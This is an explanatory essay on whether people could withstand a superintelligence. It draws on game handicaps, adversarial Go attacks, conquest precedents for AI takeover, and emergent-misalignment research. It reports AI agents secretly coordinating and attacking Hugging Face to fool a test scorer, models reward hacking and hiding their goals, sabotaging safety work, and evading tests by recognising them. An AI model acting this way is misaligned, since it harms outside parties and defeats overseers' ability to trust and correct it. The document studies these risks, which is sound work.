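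In November 2025, strong players at a chess club in Jerusalem faced the chess engine Leela in slow games, most of which Leela started without a rook. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Leela won 18 of the 31 games at rook odds, drew 8 and lost 5. This score of 71 per cent corresponds to a rating about 155 points above its opponents' average of 2,166. Leela without a rook therefore played about as well as someone rated 2,321 with all their pieces.

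Kaufman estimates that in slow games Leela would break even against a player rated about 2,400 if it started without a rook, and against a strong grandmaster, rated about 2,600, if it started without a knight. If Leela with all its pieces would be rated 3,400 at the speed it was playing, a knight would make up for 800 points of skill, the gap at which the weaker player normally scores one point in a hundred games.

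People do much worse when they have less time. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost 14–2 when Leela gave him a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it gave him a rook. In another blitz challenge, where Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight, the only titled player whom *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) names as having a winning score is the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, who won 20–14. Kaufman himself, aged 78, generally beats Leela at queen odds in slower games but generally loses in blitz. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin led a slow match at knight odds 4–3 with one game left, according to a forum thread that includes Blass (2025), so he could not lose the match.

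Leela keeps pieces on the board and positions complicated until its opponent makes a mistake. Accuracy scores measure how closely a player's moves match an engine's. In Jerusalem, nobody won at rook odds with a score below 97 per cent, and some players lost with scores above 90 per cent. According to Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* and one of his collaborators, the developers trained Leela on hundreds of thousands of games against programs that imitate human play. It therefore looks for moves that people are likely to miss, and this training made it much stronger at odds chess.

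Odds games suggest that people could hold off a far abler opponent if they had a large enough advantage in resources, enough time, and the discipline to keep things simple. A superintelligence might not give them that time. It could also have studied human weaknesses more thoroughly than Leela has, and it would have options that chess rules out, such as persuading some people to take its side.

It is hard to judge how large a handicap people need against a stronger program, even in a familiar game. In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. Some analysts thought the best human might need six stones against the strongest programs. In July 2026 the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, took two stones, worth about 18.5 points, and beat the program KataGo two games to one, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Shin had five hours for each game. KataGo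 had 20 seconds a move and couldn't calculate during Shin's turns (Yangcheng Evening News, 2026).

Shin had prepared for months, but he lost the first game after KataGo's unusual second move made his opening preparation useless, according to his account in Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. In the second game, he played a sequence of more than fifty moves that settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room for complications, Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports. He still thought that humans couldn't beat AI in an even game, and he wasn't confident of winning consistently with a two-stone handicap. The commentator Park Jung-sang gave AI some of the credit, because professionals have spent ten years training with it. People might likewise use weaker AIs to improve their chances against a stronger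 one.

### The hole in superhuman Go programs

People have also beaten KataGo without any extra stones. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, solely to defeat it. The adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. Its training took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it eventually won more than 97 per cent of its games against a superhuman version.

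The adversary's usual trick is to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group, then capture the whole ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. The adversary won 72 per cent of games even when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move. Human experts can learn the trick and use it without a computer. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists several other superhuman programs that the trick also works against.

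The adversary beats KataGo, which beats the world's best professionals, but it is otherwise bad at Go and loses to most amateurs. No set of Elo ratings can describe these results, because under the Elo formula a player who beats a champion should also beat a beginner.

KataGo's developer added examples of the trick to its training, and the improved program stopped losing to the original adversary. But in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained the adversary further, and it won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even when that version searched tens of thousands of positions per move. They also put a Go program through nine rounds of attack and defence. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the program, then won 81 per cent of games against it when the program searched fewer positions per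 move. Switching to a different kind of neural network didn't remove the weakness either.

KataGo's developer explained why the weakness is so persistent in a comment on *Beyond the board*, a post about this work. KataGo learns mostly by playing itself, and rings of this sort rarely appear in those games. They also have an enormous number of variations, differing in the size of the ring, the state of the group inside it and much else. A person sees that they all pose the same danger, but KataGo seems to learn them piecemeal. He had written earlier, in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, that a newer network handled positions close to the final capture much better, so a player needed to set the trap further ahead.

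The defeats of the Go program KataGo are good evidence that a system can be far better than people overall and still lose to a trick they find obvious. A superintelligence might have such weaknesses too, especially in situations that its training rarely covered. But Wang and colleagues found KataGo's weakness by playing a huge number of practice games against a copy that couldn't learn from its defeats. People would need similar access to a superintelligence before any real conflict, and it might notice the weakness and fix it. An AI could also search for blind spots in people, who are much harder to retrain than a Go program.

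### Chance and chaos

In chess and Go, both players can see the whole position, and nothing happens by luck. Outside such games, even a perfect reasoner has to act on imperfect measurements, and in a chaotic system small errors in those measurements grow exponentially. Pinball is a simple example. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* quotes an estimate that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the discs. Suppose someone knows the position to within a thousandth of a millimetre:

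| Collisions | Uncertainty about position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 mm |
| 2 | 0.025 mm |
| 4 | 0.6 mm |
| 6 | 16 mm |
| 8 | 390 mm |

After eight collisions, the ball could be almost anywhere on the table. Measuring its starting position a thousand times more precisely, to within a few atoms' width, would extend the prediction by only about four collisions, because the error grows about fivefold with each one and 5⁴ is 625. Wolfram's irreducibility is a different obstacle, because it rules out shortcuts in working out the result even for someone who knows the starting point exactly.

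Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue from examples like this that some tasks have a low limit on how well anyone can do them. They say that even a superintelligence with unlimited thinking power, if it had to obey the laws of physics, couldn't forecast the weather far ahead in any detail. After about ten days, today's simulations predict the weather less accurately than the local average for that time of year. Better measurements would extend this limit, but each extra day would require a large improvement.

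AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that chaos probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable. Individual neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, though nobody knows how far this affects the brain as a whole. If it does, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate a particular person precisely over a long period. Chaos is therefore a good reason to doubt the stories the paper discusses, in which an AI locked in a box makes a remark that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice and so sets off a chain of events too complicated for any person to understand.

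But an AI has little need for such delicate plans. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* replied that a good planner would choose plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. A swindler can't know whether a particular person will answer his email, but if he sends a million, he can be fairly sure that somebody will. Heninger and Johnson grant that people can often predict the statistics of simple chaotic systems, though in more complicated systems even the statistics may change unpredictably.

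An agent can also correct its course. Neither a good pinball player nor a beginner can predict where the ball will be after ten collisions, but the good player scores far more because she uses the flippers well each time the ball comes back. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, which normally swings chaotically. Rapid vibration can hold it upright, so someone who can't predict its motion can still control it.

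The post also argues that the case from chaos would rule out human planning too, yet people make plans that work. Showing that a superintelligence couldn't plan much better than people would require showing that humanity has already found nearly all the regularities worth knowing, which seems unlikely while science keeps finding new ones.

To have the advantage in a contest, a side only needs to predict events better than its opponent does. If people can predict a pinball's path for seven collisions and an AI can predict it for eleven, the AI will win most bets on the ninth collision, even though neither can predict the twentieth. Chaos could still give humanity a chance if an AI had to risk everything on one event that nobody could predict or control, but an AI that could wait would have good reason to avoid that gamble.

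### Conquests with a few hundred men

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) cites three conquests by small European forces as evidence that an AI could take over without having more power than the rest of the world combined. People who doubt that an AI could take over often say it would need that much power.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. Cortés took its emperor hostage and ruled the capital, Tenochtitlán, through him. The Aztecs drove the Spanish out in 1520. Cortés returned the next year with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and captured the city.

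Francisco Pizarro entered the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He promised peace, ambushed the emperor at their meeting, then governed through him and later through puppet rulers. One of these, Manco Inca, rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but couldn't retake the capital. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did, but by 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean.

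Kokotajlo thinks the Spanish and Portuguese invaders had better technology, but not enough to explain their success. They also had experience, since the Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands and the Portuguese had spent a century taking ports around Africa, whereas the Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with people like them. He concludes that a small AI might take over the world with a modest advantage in technology and cunning, even if it began with few resources, knew little about the world and was competing with other AIs.

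The main objection is that disease helped the conquerors. The textbook publisher Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives smallpox as much weight as Spanish weapons and strategy in the fall of Tenochtitlán. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox arrived only after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage, that it killed his allies as well as his enemies, and that disease didn't help Afonso. He adds that even if epidemics had cut the empires' strength by 90 per cent, the Spanish would still have been heavily outnumbered. His critics answer that a society losing people on that scale also loses its chain of command, so its strength falls by much more than its population.

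Allies affect the comparison more. About 99% of the soldiers on Cortés's side in the final assault were local people, many of whom resented Aztec rule. Cortés's 500 men therefore won largely by organising and then exploiting a rebellion. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* says that the Spanish also profited from conflicts among the Incas, who were in a civil war when Pizarro arrived. An AI could look for human allies in the same way, and humanity has many internal conflicts.

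Kokotajlo denies that he picked unusual cases and says the conquistadors had few failures to set against their successes, but they did have some. In 1528 the conquistador Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four made it back. In southern Chile, the Mapuche forced the Spanish to abandon their towns after 1598 and kept much of their independence into the nineteenth century. Afonso also failed to take Aden. A fair estimate of how often small forces conquer large societies would have to count all the attempts.

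Larger forces often lose too. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) examines conflicts since 1800 in which one side had at least five times the other's material power. The stronger side won about 71 per cent, but fewer than half of those after 1950. In several of the later wars, such as the American war in Vietnam, the stronger side had limited aims and could withdraw when the war no longer seemed worth fighting. An AI that regarded people as a threat to its survival might not give up so easily.

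Strong states sometimes leave weaker people alone. India could easily occupy North Sentinel Island, but it forbids visits and does not interfere with the islanders, who still live there. They survive because India has chosen restraint and would gain very little from their land.

These cases are weak evidence about a large gap in intelligence, because everyone involved was human. But they show that a side with few resources can beat one with many, and can use its enemies' own people to do so. If a small advantage was sometimes enough, a much larger one should be enough more often, though the Mapuche case shows that the weaker side's organisation and terrain also matter.

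### What happened to other animals

People usually look at other species to see what happens across a large gap in intelligence. About 50,000 years ago, the continents had more than 150 genera (groups of closely related species) of land animals weighing over 44 kilograms, most of them mammals. By 10,000 years ago, at least 97 had disappeared, according to *Assessing the Causes of Late Pleistocene Extinctions on the Continents* (Barnosky, Koch and colleagues, 2004). North America lost more than 70 per cent of its large mammal genera, and South America and Australia each lost more than 80 per cent, but Africa lost only about a fifth.

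The extinctions mostly followed the spread of humans. Africa, where humans had lived all along, had lower losses, and one common explanation is that its animals had evolved alongside human hunters and had time to adapt. If that is right, a gradual rise in AI capability might give people a better chance than a sudden one. But the climate was also changing, and Barnosky and his colleagues think that climate and human activity together determined when and where many of the animals died out. The dates are also uncertain, so researchers still argue about how much humans contributed on each continent.

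The figures since 1500 look much milder. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the main list of threatened species, had recorded 882 extinctions in that period when Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine (2022) wrote *The Sixth Mass Extinction*, about 0.04 per cent of the roughly two million named species. But nobody has assessed most of these species, particularly the invertebrates. *The Sixth Mass Extinction* extrapolates from land snails and slugs, which specialists have studied more closely, and estimates that between 7.5 and 13 per cent of all known species may have gone. This estimate depends on snails and slugs being typical. Among mammals and birds, which biologists know best, the recorded losses are between 1 and 2 per cent.

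Counting extinct species also leaves out much of the damage. Humans and their livestock now make up about 96 per cent of the total weight of mammals on Earth. Most wild mammal species have survived five centuries of growing human power, but many have much smaller populations and less land to live on.

Judging by how other animals have fared alongside humans, humanity's chance of surviving alongside a more intelligent AI could be 98 per cent or about one in three, depending on which figures we use. People resemble the large animals that did badly, since they breed slowly and occupy a lot of useful land. But neither figure can be used as the probability that humanity would survive, because the animals did not build humans or influence what humans wanted.

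### Gorillas and ants

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this worry the gorilla problem. The ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to humans, and gorillas now survive only where humans let them. People took their forests for farms and mines and hunted them for meat, though harming them wasn't the aim. But mountain gorillas have recovered from several hundred in the 1980s to just over a thousand, because people decided to protect them.

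Humans have so much power over gorillas that the gorillas' survival now depends mainly on what humans want, which varies from person to person. The gorillas' own intelligence and strength make little difference. A superintelligence might treat people better than people treat gorillas, since it would know that people had made it and could ask them what they wanted. It might also treat them worse. Humans need breathable air and a working biosphere, which gives them a selfish reason not to ruin the planet for gorillas, but a machine might need neither.

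Ants are the other common comparison. The physicist Stephen Hawking pointed out that someone building a hydroelectric dam doesn't hate ants, but will flood an anthill that is in the way. This illustrates well how indifference can kill, but it doesn't illustrate extinction very well, because there are still about 20 quadrillion ants, or more than two million for each person.

People have also tried to eradicate some ants and failed. The red fire ant reached the United States from South America in the twentieth century, and it has spread despite the government's years of trying to eradicate it with large amounts of insecticide. Humans are far more intelligent than ants, but that wasn't enough to defeat an enemy that was small, numerous, scattered and quick to breed. Humans have none of these advantages to the same degree. They are large, depend on farms and power grids, and take about twenty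 years to replace an adult. An AI might also be better at exterminating humans than the government was at exterminating ants.

### Intelligence and power

Some people think all these comparisons rest on a mistake. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, argues in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* that the story of an AI turning the planet into paperclips "confuses intelligence with power". He says the AI would need planning permission for its factories. Even if it got permission, the public would object, interest groups would go to court and activists would block the bulldozers. He points to the growing resistance to data centres as an example.

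Walsh is right that intelligence doesn't automatically bring power. The cleverest people rarely run countries. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, and for most of that time they had brains much like ours but little power over gorillas. They gained that power after many generations of building up tools, knowledge and cooperation. One species can therefore be more intelligent than another for a very long time before it gains power over it.

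A superintelligence could probably move faster, since it would start with everything humans have written down and wouldn't have to rediscover basics such as farming. Walsh's obstacles also work only if people know what the AI is doing, disagree with it and can still stop it. An AI might hide its purpose, pay or persuade people to help, be useful enough that officials want to approve its factories, or act without permission, as Cortés did on his expedition.

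Narayanan and Kapoor object to the comparison with animals for a different reason. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they criticise treating AI as a separate species. They regard it as a tool, like electricity or the internet, that people can and should keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Unlike gorillas, which never got to decide how much humans would control, people can still decide which bank accounts, laboratories and weapons an AI may use.

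That choice would make a large difference to the contest, as the missing queen does in chess. But companies and governments will be tempted to give capable AIs more control, both because the AIs are useful and because each company or government will worry that a rival will do so first. An AI could then gain a lot of power without taking it from anyone.

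## What present AI systems show about predicting stronger ones

How a superintelligence used its power would depend on its aims. Nobody can examine those aims, so people study existing AI systems and extrapolate. Some of these extrapolations have been very accurate, mostly those about how capable the next system will be. Forecasts of how it will behave have been much less accurate.

### Forecasting capability

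A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of text in a huge collection of writing. Its error, or loss, is low if it gives high probabilities to the fragments that actually come next. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of various sizes on various amounts of text, and found that one formula fitted the results well:

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of text fragments it trains on. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer can also use the formula to decide how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a bigger model and more text. Such formulas are called scaling laws.

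For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion fragments of text, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Using ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text would take a hundred times the computing power and lower the loss to about 1.81. The loss cannot fall below 1.69, because some of what people write is unpredictable. OpenAI used the same method to forecast GPT-4's loss before its training finished, based on models trained with no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power.

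A loss of 1.81 doesn't tell anyone whether the model can prove a theorem, or whether it would lie to the person using it. For capability, forecasters can turn to broader measures. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives the first three of these scores, and its page on GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) gives the last:

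| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Epoch found that the best score on the index had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. Extending that rate from GPT-5's score gives 166 for September 2026, one point below the actual score. But between GPT-4 and o1 the best score rose by only about 9 points a year, and extending that rate from o1 gives about 159 for the same month. The trend is smooth enough to be useful for a year or two, as long as the rate doesn't change.

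### A bad habit that spread

Researchers have no comparable formula for what a model will try to do. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reported an experiment that made this gap obvious. The team took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that behaved well, and fine-tuned it, which means they trained the finished model further. They used 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and didn't mention it.

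The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also changed in ways unrelated to code. It said that AIs should enslave humans, and suggested that a user who was fed up with their husband hire a hitman. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate for the fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1, a newer model, was about 50 per cent.

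The researchers then varied the training data to find the cause. Training on secure code for the same exercises had no such effect. Insecure code mostly had no such effect either when the user had asked for it, say for a class on computer security. A third group of models, trained to obey harmful requests, did so but did not become misaligned in general. Betley and colleagues concluded that the apparent intention behind the answers matters more than the code. They also trained GPT-4o only on number sequences, full of figures such as 666, that a model had produced after being told to be evil. This also led to misaligned answers, mostly when the questions had the same format as the training data.

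Before publishing this result, the team described a range of possible results to other researchers without saying which were real. Owain Evans, who led the work, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the people in this small survey didn't expect the result, and that he knew of no theory that had predicted it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post about later experiments, calls the failure to predict the result an alarming gap in people's understanding.

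The insecure code had almost no effect on weaker models, which is the worst finding for anyone who wants to predict strong systems from weak ones. A careful team that tested only weaker models would have concluded that there was nothing to worry about. Evans suspects that a model has to understand why the code is bad, including that the user hasn't asked for a flaw and may never notice it, before it can draw any wider lesson from writing it. If so, greater understanding made the problem worse. Later researchers found training data, such as bad medical advice, that produces the effect in small models too, but they already knew what to look for.

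Critics have questioned how misalignment is measured. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* argues, after checking answers by hand, that the usual scoring wrongly counts some responses as misaligned. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9 per cent) were scored as misaligned even after fine-tuning on harmless matters of taste. A rate of a few per cent is weak evidence of real misalignment. But faulty scoring can't easily explain why models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, when those fine-tuned on secure code, scored in the same way, gave almost none.

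The original experiment was also artificial, since no company trains its products to sabotage users' code. Evans described a more realistic version by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its researchers used their normal training for coding but included some tasks on which the model could cheat. As the model learned to cheat, it became misaligned in other ways, and when the researchers had it work on a safety research project, it sometimes tried to sabotage the project.

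Good habits may spread from one area to others as bad ones do, so a model with generally decent habits might extend them to situations that its developers never considered. People have also learned quickly from the surprise. Betley and colleagues cite work that traced the spread of bad habits partly to a "toxic persona" feature inside the model, and found that a little further training on good examples largely reverses it. In October 2026, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* reported misalignment rates of 27, 35 and 27 per cent after training on bad medical, financial and sports advice. By then a specialist would have guessed roughly these results, but only because of the first, unforeseen one. Learning this way is fine as long as the first result does no serious harm.

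### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. In the test, ExploitGym, each AI agent (one copy of a model working through a task in many steps) has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access.

About 1,200 AI agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data.

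The investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI in July and August, concluded that the agents had probably attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Fortune (2026) had reported in late July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's data for the answers to the test, but the investigators found that they had already worked out the hidden codes by other means. The agents believed that the scorer would reject a code unless they had obtained it in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the scorer made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their results.

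The investigators saw little sign that the agents were hostile to people. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway, while a few refused.

People could have predicted some of this in outline. AI systems have been finding unintended ways to score points for at least a decade; OpenAI recalls a boat-racing program that kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished the race. Some of the agents also began gathering access and information that might be useful for almost any task, much as instrumental convergence would suggest. And OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those were impossible. The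 agents rarely gave up, and cheating is the only way to pass an impossible task.

There were also more specific signs. Agents began leaving messages for one another during training in May, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. So this was partly a failure to look at the evidence. Still, predicting that agents will probably cheat is much less specific than predicting that 700 of them will attack another company over a check that doesn't exist, and it is hard to believe that anyone who had read every message in May would have predicted the attack.

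A model's behaviour in one setting can be a poor guide to its behaviour in another. OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises computer systems during ExploitGym, and found that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

The investigators may be wrong about the agents' motive. They relied mostly on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal all the causes of their behaviour. They also had too many transcripts to read themselves, so they used other AI agents to review them, which they describe as often unreliable. According to The Decoder, METR wants fuller inquiries after such incidents to establish, among other things, whether the misbehaviour emerged suddenly and whether the agents would have gone further in different circumstances. Those answers would help forecasters more than anything known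 so far.

### Failures that developers caught

A fair count of failures includes those caught before release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but shelved it because in internal tests it didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The company used behaviour in tests to forecast behaviour in real use, and trusted the forecast enough to give up a product. Nobody will find out whether the forecast was right, because the model isn't in use. This is often the case when a warning is heeded.

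AI systems can also help to fix the failures that tests find. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AIs carrying out alignment research had corrected ten failures it had set them as targets. If this work speeds up as AIs improve, they might fix failures as fast as new ones appear. But somebody has to notice a failure before setting it as a target, and nobody had yet noticed emergent misalignment in 2024.

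Some specialists have become more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, finds current models more aligned than he expected, though even the low end of his estimate of existential risk is 5 per cent. Good behaviour in current models is legitimate evidence, since anyone who worries more when a model misbehaves should worry less when one doesn't, at least if the good behaviour was surprising.

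### Why good behaviour in tests says less than it seems to

A model can behave well in a test because it has good aims or because it has detected that it is being tested. OpenAI calls reasoning about the test "metagaming". The agents in July spent days metagaming and still misjudged their scorer, but a more capable system would presumably guess better.

Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it fails to recognise a test. If it recognises 95 per cent of tests, a set of 100 independent tests has a more than 99 per cent chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). If a later model recognises 99.9 per cent of them, the chance falls below 10 per cent. The testers would see the failures disappear and might well conclude that their training had worked.

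For now, researchers can often read a model's intentions in the reasoning it writes before answering. In Anthropic's cheating experiment, when a model was asked about its goals, it wrote in its reasoning that it really wanted as much reward as possible, but that people wouldn't like this. It then told the user that it aimed to be helpful and harmless. Evans thinks today's models are bad at controlling what they write down, which gives him some hope, but he notes that they are quickly getting better at reasoning without writing anything.

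Tests are also becoming too easy for the best models, and a test that a model passes completely can't show how far the model's ability exceeds it. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. In May 2026, METR said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that results above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The best models had already reached that level. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

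People can test a stronger system's mathematical ability by writing harder problems, since a computer can check a proof that no human could have found. Its conduct is harder to measure. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* points out that people can read through what a weaker system has done and judge whether it was acceptable, but cannot judge a system smarter than themselves this way. If a superintelligence proposed a new design for the power grid, engineers might be unable to tell whether an unusual component was there for efficiency or to give the AI control.

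Finally, no existing system has been in a position to overpower humanity. A general may have obeyed civilians for thirty years, but if he never commanded enough troops to seize the capital, his record doesn't show what he would do with them. He may well be loyal, as most generals are. But nobody can safely test what an AI would do with that much power. Testers could stage a false opportunity to take over, but they would have to fool a system far more capable than themselves. Giving it a real opportunity would risk an actual takeover.

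All this also weakens pessimistic inferences. The agents in July were trying to get a pass mark, which is very different from wanting control of the planet. A superintelligence trained by different methods might have none of their faults.

### Irving's phase shift

Geoffrey Irving, who estimated a 50 per cent chance of extinction, thinks the largest gap in the evidence is between human-level and superhuman systems. He now leads research at Resolution, a new organisation that works on aligning superintelligence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, he predicted a "phase shift" between those two levels and said of present research, "None of the data you have is on that distribution."

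Irving's reason is that developers shape a model by rewarding behaviour they approve of, which works while they can tell good work from bad. Once the model is better than its supervisors, it can also be rewarded for work that only looks good to them. Irving compares this to training a Go program against one weak opponent. The program soon learns tricks that beat only that opponent, then loses badly to a strong player. Irving was once a decent amateur player, and says that too many games against weaker players made him worse.

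Many developers hope to get round this by having AIs help with supervision, for example by making two of them argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. In an experiment at OpenAI with human debaters and physics problems, the dishonest side found it could win by making an argument so long and complicated that neither debater could find the mistake in it, and the judge couldn't tell that there was one. Irving says nobody has a good solution to this. Researchers can't study the problem properly with present models, because the models' debates break down after a few exchanges.

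Irving also doubts that good behaviour will carry over by itself. Around 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind model that had learned to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it wrote racist poems. Irving recalls that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, took the opposite view when they discussed the question at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew.

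Sparrow was a weak model, and stronger models generally apply a lesson more widely. Irving grants this but doesn't want everyone's survival to depend on it. Emergent misalignment gives his caution some support, because there the stronger models applied the wrong lesson more widely.

He allows that the shift could go well. A model that is close enough to good when it passes human level might keep steering its own training in a good direction and end up better than its makers, while one that starts slightly further off might get worse. If the outcome depends on the starting point like this, it is predictable in principle, as with the two long-run patterns that Israeli and Goldenfeld described. But nobody knows how close to good a model would have to start. Irving hopes to find out with mathematical models of superhuman systems and small experiments designed to reproduce their problems. It is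 too early to say whether either will work.

### Correcting mistakes on the way

The main reply to Irving is that people won't go from today's systems to a superintelligence in one step. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that alignment advances through many rounds of experiment and doesn't need a single brilliant idea. It also claims that models have already passed the point where reliable human supervision alone can keep them safe, and that alignment has kept improving. If that is right, developers have already crossed part of Irving's gap without the break he expects. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, is less sure. He told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman yet.

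*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes a plan with two stages. Developers first build an AI of roughly human ability that they can trust as they would an exceptionally honest and competent person. They then have it work out how to align much stronger AIs. The advantage is that people need to check only a system they can still understand. But copies of this AI would face a problem that honest, competent people have not yet solved, though the copies would have far more hours to spend on it.

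Gradual progress helps more when people catch more of the mistakes. Suppose there are ten generations of AI between now and superintelligence, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a flaw that would be fatal if nobody found it. With no checking, the chance of getting through all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. It rises to about 78 per cent if people catch half the flaws, and to about 95 per cent if they catch nine in ten. The last two figures hold only if the tenth generation is as easy to check as the first, which Irving doubts. He is also right that mistakes in alignment differ from mistakes in capability. Reed, who interviewed him, writes in a summary that developers who build a weak model notice and try again, but a serious enough failure of alignment may be irreversible.

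Gradualists can answer that a badly aligned system would probably have revealed itself by misbehaving for smaller gains before it was able to take over. The agents in July revealed themselves when they attacked a company for nothing and wrote down their reasons in plain English. A more patient system might pass up small gains, but developers would have to be unlucky to get a system that patient without first seeing several clumsier attempts.

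Warnings only help if people act on them in time. The agents' messages were first seen at OpenAI more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The company took the attack much more seriously than the messages. It paused some of its training, extended its monitoring, and began teaching its models to stay within their tasks and permissions. A month after announcing those changes, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't do that reliably. The fault had persisted, though improved checks found it before release this time.
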